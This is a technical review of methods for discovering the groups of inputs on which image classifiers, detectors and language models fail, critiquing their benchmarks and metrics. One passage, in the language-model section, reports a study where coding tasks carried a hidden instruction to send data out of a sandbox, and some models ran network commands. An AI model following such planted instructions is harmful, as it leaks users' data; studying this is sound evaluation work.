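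On Waterbirds, LADDER found that the classifier's accuracy was linked to water backgrounds and also to the bird's posture. The classifier was right on 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of other waterbirds. On the CXR14 chest X-rays, a pneumothorax classifier was right on about 98% of pneumothorax patients with a chest drain and 31% of those without one.

The last gap is probably too large. In their table of repair results, Ghosh and colleagues give an accuracy of 60.3% for patients without drains under ordinary training, almost twice as high. LADDER introduces another form of selection on error because it uses the classifier's own features, which also determine the classifier's answer, to classify images as with or without a drain. A patient whom the classifier misses is therefore more likely to end up in the group "without a drain", whatever the X-ray shows.

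The groups were still useful for repair. LADDER retrains the classifier's last layer once for each attribute, on data balanced for that attribute, and chooses the version that best fits each new image. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 60.3% to 76.2% on CXR14.

### CB-SLICE: a model that predicts concepts first

Captions and language models describe a failure without using the classifier's internals, so their explanation can be plausible but wrong. *CB-SLICE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model. This kind of model first predicts named concepts from the image, such as "black bill" or "forest", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The model for Waterbirds used 112 concepts for parts of birds and four for backgrounds.

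**Step 1: find the concepts behind the errors.** For every misclassified validation image, CB-SLICE sets one concept at a time to "absent" and then to "present" and measures how much the model's answer changes:

T = (1 − c) × D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c × D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here c is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the original set of label probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the label probabilities after the two changes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. CB-SLICE averages T over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

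Suppose the model calls a landbird a waterbird with probability 0.9 and gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8. The second part of the model receives only yes-or-no concepts, so "medium size" already counts as present, and setting it to present changes nothing. If setting it to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.3, D is 1.03 and T is 0.2 × 1.03, or 0.21. If the probability of "medium size" had been 0.99, T would be only 0.01. The score can therefore be low even for a concept that the model gets wrong very confidently.

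In the second step, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images. It converts the probability c of each chosen concept to a logit, ln(c / (1 − c)), and fits a Gaussian mixture to these logits. Two additional training terms favour slices whose images share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, a slice might contain small birds that the model predicted to be medium-sized.

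In the third step, CB-SLICE explains each slice. It again changes one concept at a time, but now measures how much this shifts the image's probability of belonging to the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords, each marked as correctly or wrongly predicted.

These marks separate two kinds of fault. In one test, MNIST-Sum, the model must add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In one slice, it misread the right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised both 1s but answered wrongly, because nearly all pairs of 1s in training were red and these were uncoloured. More varied handwriting might help with the first fault, and more uncoloured pairs of 1s with the second.

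The keywords also suggest that errors on Waterbirds have causes besides the background, which is the usual explanation. In one slice of landbirds on water, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the images with that label show waterbirds. The model classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not determine its predictions.

### How ten good examples can sit in a bad slice

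The researchers compared CB-SLICE with four earlier slice discovery methods and k-means. Each cell gives precision-at-10, then purity, which is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the ground-truth slice. The results in every column except the first are for a concept bottleneck model with both parts trained together.

| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
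|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 5% | 0.62 / 24% | 0.25 / 25% | 0.83 / 76% |
| CelebA | 0.61 / 49% | 0.64 / 53% | 0.40 / 39% | 0.84 / 66% |
| MetaShift | 0.75 / 58% | 0.86 / 40% | 0.50 / 44% | 0.91 / 86% |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 14% | 0.41 / 2% | 0.50 / 56% | 1.00 / 95% |

On Waterbirds with an ordinary network, about half of the ten most typical images came from the right group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Precision-at-10 depends only on the top of the ranking. If a slice holds 200 landbirds and only the ten most typical are on water, precision-at-10 is perfect but purity is 5%. Someone who looks at those ten images will guess the right description. But if the model is right on 83% of landbirds on water and 99% of those on land, its accuracy on the slice is about 98%, which hides its weakness on landbirds on water.

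The 5% is no better than a method would score by returning all the landbirds or all the waterbirds. Only 155 of the 2,877 landbirds were on water and 44 of the 819 waterbirds were on land, or 5.4% in each case. The researchers had resampled the validation data to match the training data, so that the methods could not benefit from a balanced set.

This resampling also helps explain why Domino scored 0.53 here but 1.0 in the FACTS paper, where Yenamandra and colleagues used the balanced test data, with at least 642 images in each true slice. The number of slices matters too. An automatic criterion gave Domino four slices on Waterbirds, whereas its developers normally fit 25.

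CB-SLICE's purity benefits from step 2, because a slice made only of errors contains no correctly classified birds. Judging from the reported accuracies, its Waterbirds model made about 95 errors. About 30 of the 38 misclassified landbirds were on water, and 16 of the 57 misclassified waterbirds were on land. Putting all the misclassified landbirds in one slice and all the misclassified waterbirds in another would give an average purity of about 53%, more than twice Domino's 24%. The clustering accounts for at most the remaining rise to 76%. Some of that rise may be luck, because CB-SLICE divided the 95 errors into ten slices, and small slices are more likely to be pure by chance.

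HiBug2 had a different disadvantage. The researchers ran it on all classes together because the slices within a single class were too small to score. A rule such as "forest" therefore covers landbirds as well as waterbirds, and most landbirds in a forest are easy to classify.

The CelebA results are hard to interpret. The task is to predict a person's sex, and the paper names women with heavy makeup as one of the two error slices. But its accuracy table divides women by lipstick instead, and the model is less accurate on women without lipstick (70.7%) than on women with it (98.2%). If the scored group was women with heavy makeup, it may not have been an error slice.

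CB-SLICE requires concept labels that cover the possible causes of failure and a model with the bottleneck architecture. Using that architecture changes the model under test. Accuracy on waterbirds on land was 75.0% for the ordinary network and 63.6% for the jointly trained bottleneck model. On outdoor cats in MetaShift, it was 68% and 38%, respectively. An engineer who trained a bottleneck model only to diagnose an ordinary network might therefore find faults that are absent or milder in the ordinary network.

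### GH-ESD: hypotheses about single objects

A detector can miss just one of 20 vehicles in a street photograph, so a slice of whole photographs is too coarse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a slice discovery method for single objects in *SliceLens* (December 2025) and later renamed it GH-ESD.

It gets its hypotheses from two sources. A language model reads a short description of the task and suggests likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns those descriptions into phrases such as "bicycle obscured by a person".

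To test a phrase, GH-ESD marks a region of the image and has the vision-language model answer whether the region matches. The matching score compares the model's raw scores z for the two possible answers:

P(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the raw score for "yes" is 2 higher than for "no", the matching score is 0.88. Errors became more frequent as the matching score for "bicycle obscured by a person" rose, so GH-ESD accepted that hypothesis. It rejected "bicycle at night" because the objects that matched it best had lower error rates.

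Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark from the real mistakes of several object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects. The benchmark uses more than 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Experts defined 42 error slices, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding and correcting their members. Examples include closed umbrellas that a detector misses and rubbish containers that it labels as trucks.

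The slices are more realistic than pasted birds, but the researchers removed every error outside the slices by replacing the model's prediction with the correct answer. This makes it possible to recognise a false discovery. It also makes the search easier than on a detector's real output, where many errors belong to no slice.

The first version reported a precision-at-10 of 0.73 for detection, compared with 0.31 for the best competitor, an older version of HiBug2. Adding HiBug2 itself, which scored 0.63, reduced the lead from 0.42 to 0.10.

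GH-ESD returned only 102 slices, though, while HiBug2 returned 3,666. Of GH-ESD's slices, 74% matched a ground-truth slice in meaning, and together they covered 90% of the ground-truth slices. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches and had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgments may have been biased towards their wording.

To test a repair, the researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on images in which a person partly hides a bicycle. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it to 28.6. The weighted run also used a learning rate five times as high, which may explain some of the difference.

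### Famous biases and unknown ones

GH-ESD scored a perfect 1.00 on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But its language model received a description of Waterbirds that mentioned cropping out the birds and "transferring them onto different backgrounds", so it could propose the background as the shortcut with little help from the data. Waterbirds has also been public since 2019, so the training data of recent language models probably includes papers that name its shortcut.

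The tests of CB-SLICE have a similar problem. The researchers added the four backgrounds to the concepts for Waterbirds, "red" to those for MNIST-Sum, and the indoor and outdoor attributes to those for MetaShift, so the list of concepts always included the known cause. When the cause isn't known in advance, the list might omit it, and then the method could at best name a related concept.

*SpurLens* (2025), which looks for spurious cues in models that answer questions about images, points out that such models may fail on Waterbirds because the pasted birds look odd, even if the models do not rely on the background. Zhang and colleagues criticise Waterbirds because its link between bird and background is too strong, and NICO++ because its contexts are narrow and ambiguous.

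High scores on these datasets show that a method works when a single strong shortcut divides the errors cleanly, but they are a poor guide to harder cases. Domino scored perfectly on the balanced Waterbirds data but got 0.27 on the hardest version of NICO++, and it missed most of the planted slices in its own benchmark.

Some results were new to the researchers, such as the ants on flowers, the waterbirds that were not flying and the landbirds of the wrong size. These are better evidence that the methods can find something unexpected, but they can't be used to calculate a discovery rate, because nobody knows which other failures the methods missed. *CB-SLICE* assesses its unmatched slices only by inspection.

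New datasets could make the tests harder to pass from memory. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) introduces Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and a task of telling animals from plants that has no practical spurious correlation. The paper checks benchmarks for robust training, but both datasets could also be used to test slice discovery. Knowledge of Waterbirds would help a method less on Citybirds, and any shortcut the method reported on the animal-plant task would probably be a false alarm.

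On GH-ESD's own benchmark, precision-at-10 for detection was 0.62 with only the hypotheses that the language model generated from the task description, and 0.21 with only those drawn from the images. This suggests that most of GH-ESD's success came from difficulties that a language model could predict from prior knowledge. In the segmentation test, GH-ESD found a match for 20 of the 21 slices. The exception was surfboards on land, which the segmentation model missed because it associated surfboards with water.

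## Gaze and head-pose networks: clustering failures by cause for safety analysis

When a safety engineer finds a group of images on which a network fails, the remedy depends on the cause. More training images may help a network that misreads unusual head poses, but not one whose possible answers leave out the correct one. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise even when no component is broken, require engineers to identify situations in which a system may be unsafe and to plan countermeasures. According to *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020), ISO/PAS 21448 lets engineers set an accuracy target but leaves them liable for hazardous situations missing from their test set.

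Fahmy and colleagues worked with IEE, an in-car sensor supplier that was developing a gaze detector. A camera on the instrument panel films the driver, and a network assigns each eye image to one of eight directions, such as top left or bottom centre. The researchers trained and tested the network on images from UnityEyes, an eye simulator. The network was right on 96% of 132,630 test images, which left 5,371 failures. Their method, HUDD, sorts such failures into clusters whose members should share a cause.

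### Heatmaps of the neurons that mattered

HUDD assumes that two images that fail for the same reason will have similar patterns of important neurons. It measures importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the network's answer and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it:

Rᵢ = Σₗ [ zᵢₗ / (z₁ₗ + z₂ₗ + …) ] × Rₗ

Rₗ is the relevance of neuron l in one layer, and Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i in the layer before it. The contribution zᵢₗ is typically the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to l, counting only positive weights. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two neurons in the previous layer contributed 3 and 1 to it. The first receives three-quarters of the relevance, 0.45, and the second receives 0.15.

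The method then works as follows:

1. For every failing image, record the relevance of each neuron in a layer. This table of values is the heatmap, and for one layer of the gaze network's architecture it has 43,264 entries. HUDD rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Measure the distance between every two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their heatmaps.
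3. Start with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two clusters that add least to the variance within clusters. Stop at the number of clusters beyond which further division makes them little tighter.
4. Repeat this for each layer and keep the layer with the tightest clusters.
5. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and name the unsafe condition.

On the gaze network, HUDD produced 16 clusters. An engineer who looked at five images from each would see 80 images, or 1.5% of the failures. Fahmy and colleagues describe five of the clusters:

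| Cluster | What the images share | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Pupil barely visible because of an unlikely face position | Improve the simulator |
| C2 | Pupil barely visible because the eye is closed | Add an output class |
| C3, C4 | Gaze angle close to the boundary between two directions | Retrain on more such images |
| C5 | Eye looking straight ahead, a direction with no class | Add an output class |

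The wrong predictions alone would not have revealed these causes. The network classified some of the eyes in C5 as "top centre" and others as "top left", although the cause was the same. It also predicted "top centre" for images in C3, where the cause was different. Domino's mixture favours slices with a single predicted label, so it would tend to split C5.

### Checking the causes against the simulator

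The simulator records how it made each image, so Fahmy and colleagues could check whether the clusters matched plausible causes. They listed properties and the values at which they expected failures, such as the angles that separate two gaze directions. A cluster passed if one of these properties varied at most half as much within it as among all failures, and if the property's average in the cluster was close to one of the listed values.

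| Network | Failures | Clusters that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 15 of 17 |

The paper counts 16 gaze clusters in one place and 15 here. Each gaze direction spans 45 degrees, and any average within a quarter of that width from a boundary counts as close, so half of all possible gaze angles are close to a boundary. A tight cluster could pass the test by luck, and Fahmy and colleagues did not report how often random clusters would pass.

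The two head-pose clusters that did not pass showed faces with visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. This is a plausible cause of the failures, but it was not on the list of causes to look for.

Clustering can also miss a cause that all the failures share. The head-pose network was right on 94% of its training images but only 44% of its test images. Fahmy and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the change of face, because the training images showed six simulated people and the test images showed a seventh. Every failure involved this unfamiliar face, so clustering could not separate the failures by face. An engineer would have to compare the failures with other images to notice this cause.

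HUDD can also select new training images that resemble the clusters. Retraining on them raised the head-pose network's accuracy from 44.1% to 68.1%, but the better of two baselines that did not use the clusters to select images reached 66.7%. On the four networks trained with simulated images, HUDD's lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from retraining on additional images, whether or not they were selected using the clusters.

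### SAFE: clustering by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a relevance rule for every type of layer, but companies often buy networks they cannot inspect or modify. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed SAFE, which needs only the failing images. SAFE computes an embedding for each image with VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, then compresses the embeddings and clusters them with DBSCAN.

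DBSCAN groups points that lie in dense regions. A point with enough neighbours within a set distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and DBSCAN labels any remaining points as noise. Unlike k-means, it can find clusters of any shape and doesn't have to assign every image to a cluster.

SAFE is easier to use than HUDD, but its clusters are less closely tied to the causes of failure. HUDD's heatmaps record which neurons contributed to the wrong answer, whereas SAFE's VGG-16 embedding of an image is the same whatever network is under test. SAFE therefore groups failures that look alike, but their shared appearance may not be what caused them.

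### Ninety-nine ways to cluster failures

HUDD and SAFE differ in several steps, so comparing them does not show which choices matter. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested the steps separately in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They used 11 sources of features: four pretrained networks, each with and without further training on the task's images, two kinds of heatmap, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. They combined each source with three options for compression (UMAP, principal component analysis or none) and three clustering algorithms (k-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that allows for clusters of different densities), giving 99 pipelines in total.

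The researchers tested these on six automotive networks. Besides gaze, eye closure and head pose, the tasks were to detect unattended children, predict steering angles and locate other cars. To know the true causes of failure, they altered test images in nine ways:

- They covered part of the driver's face with a hand, a mask, sunglasses or ordinary glasses.
- They added noise or blur, darkened the image, or shrank it inside a black border.
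- They put an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine, on the back seat.

Attaoui and colleagues altered only images that the network had classified correctly, so that the alteration would cause the failure. Not every alteration suits every network, so there were 29 combinations of network and cause. Unlike the creators of SpotCheck, they did not retrain the networks to fail. Their approach is closer to how a failure might arise on the road, where a camera shakes or a driver puts on a mask.

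They scored each pipeline on purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. Coverage is the share of causes that are present in at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster. They mixed in natural failures to make the search more realistic, and excluded clusters with no altered images.

| Pipeline | Average purity | Causes covered | Clusters with planted causes |
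|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 of 29 | 174 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 of 29 | 179 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 of 29 | 161 |
| VGG-16, no compression, k-means | 93.2% | 17 of 29 | 19 |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the first pipeline, partly because it worked best on rare causes. Its average coverage over the six networks was 96.7%. However, the coverage measure is lenient because it doesn't require a cluster to contain many of the images with a given cause. The pipeline's clusters had between two and 76 images, and a cluster of two blurred images would count as covering blur. SpotCheck's discovery rate is stricter because the matching slices must together contain most of the planted group.

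Further training on the task's images made the clusters worse, probably because those images did not include the alterations. Heatmaps also did worse than pretrained networks. Blur and darkness affect every pixel, while a heatmap shows which parts of the image most affected the network's output, so two blurred faces with shadows in different places can have different heatmaps. But the test favours clustering by appearance, because images with the same planted cause share a visible change. A pretrained network can group them without any information about why the network under test failed.

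The researchers used simulator settings to assign likely causes to the natural failures of three networks. On these failures, HUDD's heatmaps combined with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity, at 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended pipeline, but their coverage was lower (91% compared with 100%). This is weak evidence that heatmaps work better on natural failures, because 279 of the eye-closure network's 283 failures fell under one cause, "unrealistic image", so almost any cluster of them would be nearly pure.

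### Rare causes

An unsafe condition may account for only a few of the failures in a test set. Attaoui and colleagues therefore created ten more sets of failures for each network, with a random number of images per cause. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than the median share of failures, 18%. The recommended pipeline covered 100% of frequent causes and 85% of infrequent ones. With K-means on uncompressed VGG-16 features, coverage fell from 86% to 51%, because K-means tends to make clusters of similar size and spreads a small group among them.

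No pipeline did well on causes behind fewer than 5% of the failures. According to the paper's abstract, the good results hold even for causes seen in a small percentage of failing images, but this is true only down to about 5%. That is a share of the failures, not of all the images, so on a network with 96% accuracy, a cause behind 5% of the failures affects one test image in 500.

### Does a cluster correspond to one fault?

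Software testers prefer tests that reveal many faults to tests that reveal the same fault many times. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to neural networks in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, counting each cluster of failures as one fault. They computed features with VGG-16, added the correct label and the network's prediction as features, compressed the result with UMAP and clustered it with HDBSCAN. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this gave 187 clusters for a 12-layer network and 177 for ResNet20.

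They then tested whether each cluster was a separate fault:

1. Take one cluster and set aside a random 15% of its images.
2. Retrain the network on the original training data plus the other 85% of the cluster.
3. Measure accuracy on the 15% and on all the other clusters.

If the images in a cluster fail because of one fault, training on most of them should improve accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on other clusters should improve less if those clusters have other faults. The researchers tested this on the ten largest clusters of each network, with five random splits per cluster. The original network's accuracy on every cluster was zero because the clusters contain only its mistakes.

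Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), repeated the test on four other kinds of data, with three randomly chosen clusters for each. The table combines the results of the two studies.

| Data and task | Gain on the same cluster | Gain on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network (2021) | 66.6 | 27.7 |
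| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 (2021) | 69.0 | 29.8 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (2026) | 67 | 21 |
| Udacity, steering angles (2026) | 87 | 19 |
| AndroZoo, malware in Android apps (2026) | 81 | 32 |
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews (2026) | 79 | 16 |

The pattern is consistent across images, text and software. In the 2021 study, even the least improved cluster gained 55 points, while the average gain on other clusters never exceeded 31. The clusters are clearly not random collections of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault, but the test, as designed, cannot establish that.

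One problem is that similar images tend to improve together, whatever made them fail. The clustering groups similar images, so the 15% are bound to resemble the images in the retraining data. Labels add to this effect in the 2021 study because they were among the features. If a cluster contains mostly cats that the network classified as dogs, training on more of these cats makes the network more likely to answer "cat", which helps with the remaining cats but not with misclassified trucks. The researchers could have separated these explanations by retraining on random groups of mistakes with the same correct and predicted labels.

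A cluster with two faults would also pass. If half the cats fail because they are in the dark and half because they are partly hidden, a random split puts both kinds in the 85% and the 15%. Retraining could then fix both faults, and accuracy on the 15% would rise as it would for a single fault. A more demanding test would retrain only on the cats in the dark and measure the effect on the partly hidden ones.

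The test also cannot detect one fault spread over several clusters, because it averages the results for all the clusters not used in retraining. Suppose each fault of the 12-layer network had produced six clusters. Retraining on one would then help five of the remaining 186. Even if those five reached 66.6%, the average would rise by only about one point.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that the other clusters also improved because repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. But some of the gain may come from retraining itself, since all these images are mistakes of one particular network, and a network trained a second time makes partly different mistakes. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how much of the gain this explains. The HiBug2 paper had reached the opposite conclusion about faults, after repairing one group of teddy bears changed accuracy on other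 groups.

### Counting clusters as faults

The 99-pipeline study provides a more direct check because the causes of the failures were known. The recommended pipeline needed 174 clusters to cover 28 causes, or 6.2 clusters per cause. The pipeline with ResNet-50, which Zhang and colleagues used for their images, had 6.6. Attaoui and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, since an engineer can quickly look through a few redundant clusters. But anyone who counted clusters as faults would count each fault about six times on average.

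Researchers still count faults this way. *GIST* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) treats the clusters as fault types when choosing which existing test sets to reuse on a new network. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) reports 319 faults for a network trained on CIFAR-10, 690 for one trained on CIFAR-100, and 5,801 for one trained on ImageNet.

Their tool, CAFD, ranks unlabelled images by how likely they are to reveal a failure, so that people label the most useful ones first. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues score it by the fault detection rate:

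fault detection rate = faults revealed / min(images selected, total faults)

The denominator is the largest number of faults the selected images could reveal, at one fault per image. When CAFD selected 100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its rate was 0.75, so those images covered 75 different clusters of failures. The best competing method scored 0.68. If clusters outnumbered faults here as they did in the 99-pipeline study, 75 clusters might represent only about 12 faults. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the counts because the researchers scored every method on the same clusters, but a method that tends to select images from faults split into many clusters would still have an advantage.

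### Wrong for the same reason

The retraining test measures whether the same training images help with two mistakes. InfEmbed, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on SpotCheck in 2023, similarly treats two mistakes as "wrong for the same reason" if the training data influenced them alike. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hip fracture detector moved to a new hospital. It might fail on some X-rays because it had learned to rely on a signal from the first hospital's scanner, and on others because they show kinds of patients missing from its training data. The two groups of X-rays could look alike even though the failures have different causes.

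InfEmbed estimates the influence of a training example z′ on the loss of a test example z as

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L gives how the loss on an example changes with each of the network's parameters, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained network. Calculating the influence of every training example on a test example gives a list of influences, which would be 50,000 numbers long for 50,000 training images. Wang and colleagues compress this list into a short embedding, built so that the dot product of two examples' embeddings approximates the influence of one on the other. They group the embeddings with k-means, and they prove that test examples with similar embeddings have similar lists of influences.

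If only the last layer of the network counts, two test examples tend to fall into the same group when this product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here x is an example's values in the last hidden layer, y is the correct label written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Suppose a vehicle detector gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.1 on one photograph of a car and 0.2 on another. The first factor is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If the detector instead gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.95 on the second car, the factor is only 0.09. If the second photograph shows an empty road and the detector gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.8, the factor is −1.44. The formula therefore separates misses from both correct answers and false alarms, without a setting like Domino's exponent γ.

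This definition can be close to the older ones. In this simple case, the formula combines similar features with similar labels and predictions, all of which Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used. Including earlier layers adds information about how the network learned.

An engineer may still define a cause differently. In HUDD's cluster C5, the eyes looked straight ahead and the network had no class for that direction. If the network labelled a "top left" eye "top centre" and a "top centre" eye "top left", the first factor in the formula would be negative, and Wang and colleagues' method would probably put the two images in different groups. The engineer would treat them as one problem with one remedy.

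### Failures without an error rate

HUDD, SAFE and the 99 pipelines cluster only the failures, so they can't give the error rate for each kind of image. Suppose a cluster contains 300 images of eyes that are almost closed. If the test set has 400 such images, the network fails on 75% of them and has a serious weakness. If it has 30,000, the network fails on 1%, below its overall error rate of 4%. The cluster looks the same in both cases, but only the first would be an error slice.

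Assigning the remaining images to the nearest cluster does not solve this. Fahmy and colleagues point out that every new image, including those the network handles correctly, will be closest to some cluster. When HUDD selects images for retraining, it therefore limits how many each cluster may receive:

limit = test set size × 0.3 × (1 − accuracy) × the cluster's share of the failures

For the gaze network, this allows about 1,600 images in total, so a cluster with a tenth of the failures would receive about 160. The formula assumes that the new images have the same error rate and mix of causes as the test set. It can limit the number of images to label, but it doesn't measure how often the network fails under any particular condition.

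Wang and colleagues cluster all the test images, so each group has an error rate. The user can ask for every group above a chosen size and below a chosen accuracy, and the method keeps dividing the data until it finds such groups or the pieces become too small. But the groups depend on the labels and predictions, so selection on error can affect these error rates, as it can with Domino.

An engineer can get a fairer figure by turning the description of a cluster into a rule that doesn't depend on the network's outputs. For simulated eyes, UnityEyes records how far apart the eyelids are in every image, so the engineer can count the failures among all eyes below a given opening. For photographs, CAFD similarly uses concepts derived from CLIP, and divides the number of failing images that contain a concept by the number of all images that contain it. Because CAFD calculates this on the training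 images, the result may understate how often the network fails on new images with the same concept.

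## Language models: grouping failures across tasks

A language model may translate a contract, solve an equation and write a program. These tasks have no common set of answers, so an engineer can't check all the model's answers against one set of labels, as they could for a gaze detector that chooses from the same eight directions for every image. Researchers therefore tend to describe a language model's error slices as skills. *EvalTree* (2025), for example, defines a "weakness profile" as a list of capabilities on which a model does badly, such as analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

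Many tasks also lack a simple answer key, so a second language model often acts as the judge, and its mistakes can cluster too. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) ran 630 tests in which a programming task contained a hidden instruction to send data out of a sandbox. In one family of attacks, the judge reported success rates of 73% to 100%, depending on the model, but the sandbox recorded no network commands because the models had only described the malicious script. In another family, the judge counted no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the sandbox recorded network commands in 30% of that model's runs.

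A model can also succeed on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats each prompt as having its own probability of failure, so a few attempts can miss a failure. If a model fails a prompt 20% of the time, a tester who tries it three times will see no failure 51% of the time.

Grouping prompts by topic is not enough either. A model may get one algebra question wrong because of an arithmetic error and another because it misread the instructions, and it may also misread the instructions for a history question. Failures are easier to group when the task is narrow. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three text filters matched 51.7% of the errors Qwen-7B made when writing MLIR, a language that compilers use internally. One filter, which looked for three nonexistent operators, matched 35%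 of the errors.

### FailureScope: grouping tasks by which models fail them

FailureScope, from June 2026, relies mainly on the pattern of passes and failures across models. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six public benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. The 18 models include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-nano from 2026, a Claude Sonnet and a Claude Haiku, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. The other twelve are open models from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of the GPT-5.4 or Claude models failed.

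Each task has two lists of numbers. One is an embedding of its text, and the other records which of the 18 models passed it. Saban scales both lists to length 1 and joins them:

z = [α × text embedding, (1 − α) × pass/fail pattern]

With a mixing weight α of 0.1, the squared distance between two tasks is 0.01 times the squared distance between their texts plus 0.81 times the squared distance between their pass/fail patterns, so the patterns count 81 times as much. If a mathematics question and a law question have very different texts, with a squared distance of 1.5, but the same models fail both, their combined squared distance is only 0.015. Two similar mathematics questions with a squared text distance of 0.2 and a squared pattern distance of 0.5 are further apart, at 0.407.

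UMAP then compresses the joined lists, and HDBSCAN clusters them. Saban split the largest cluster (278 tasks) in two, bringing the total to 25. GPT-5.4 named each cluster based on five typical tasks. Most clusters (86.7%) mixed tasks from different benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming.

### What a silhouette score of 0.119 means

GEORGE used the silhouette score to choose its number of clusters. For one task, the score is

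s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other tasks in its cluster and b is the average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster. A task well inside a distinct cluster scores close to 1, a task halfway between two clusters scores 0, and a task closer to another cluster scores below 0. FailureScope's average is 0.119. A task with a = 0.88 and b = 1 would score about the same, so a typical task is only slightly closer to its own cluster than to the next one.

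To check whether such a low score could still reflect a real pattern, Saban ran a permutation test, which keeps the cluster labels fixed, shuffles each model's results among the tasks and recalculates the silhouette score. The shuffling preserves each model's overall pass rate but removes any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. The average score over 1,000 shuffles was −0.085, and no shuffle scored as high as the real data.

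This result is weaker than it looks. HDBSCAN fitted the clusters to the real results, so they would fit shuffled results badly even if the original pattern were an accident, as would clusters found in random numbers. A fairer test would form new clusters after every shuffle, which Saban thought would take too much computation. Shuffling also removes ordinary differences in difficulty, so the test would detect a pattern even if some tasks were just harder for every model.

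The number of clusters is uncertain too. When Saban reran the clustering for the permutation test, the result was 23 clusters and a silhouette of 0.140, although the procedure fixes its random seed. How missing data was handled made a bigger difference. The older models had no results on three benchmarks, and 55.2% of the pass/fail table was empty. Saban filled each gap with that model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gave ten clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. Those clusters may simply separate tasks with missing results from the rest, so the higher silhouette does not necessarily mean they are better.

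### Failures that may belong to the grader

The raw results suggest a more basic problem. The four newer models all failed the same 356 of 500 questions (71%) from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If they had guessed independently among the four options, all four would have been wrong on only 32%. They also all failed the same 453 of 500 basic Python exercises. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions and Llama 3 70B only 7%.

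A fault in the scoring, such as a program that misreads the answers, is a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge. Clusters built on such results would group tasks by how the grader handled them. Finding a broken grader is useful, but an engineer who read only the cluster names would conclude that GPT-5.4 needed more training in business.

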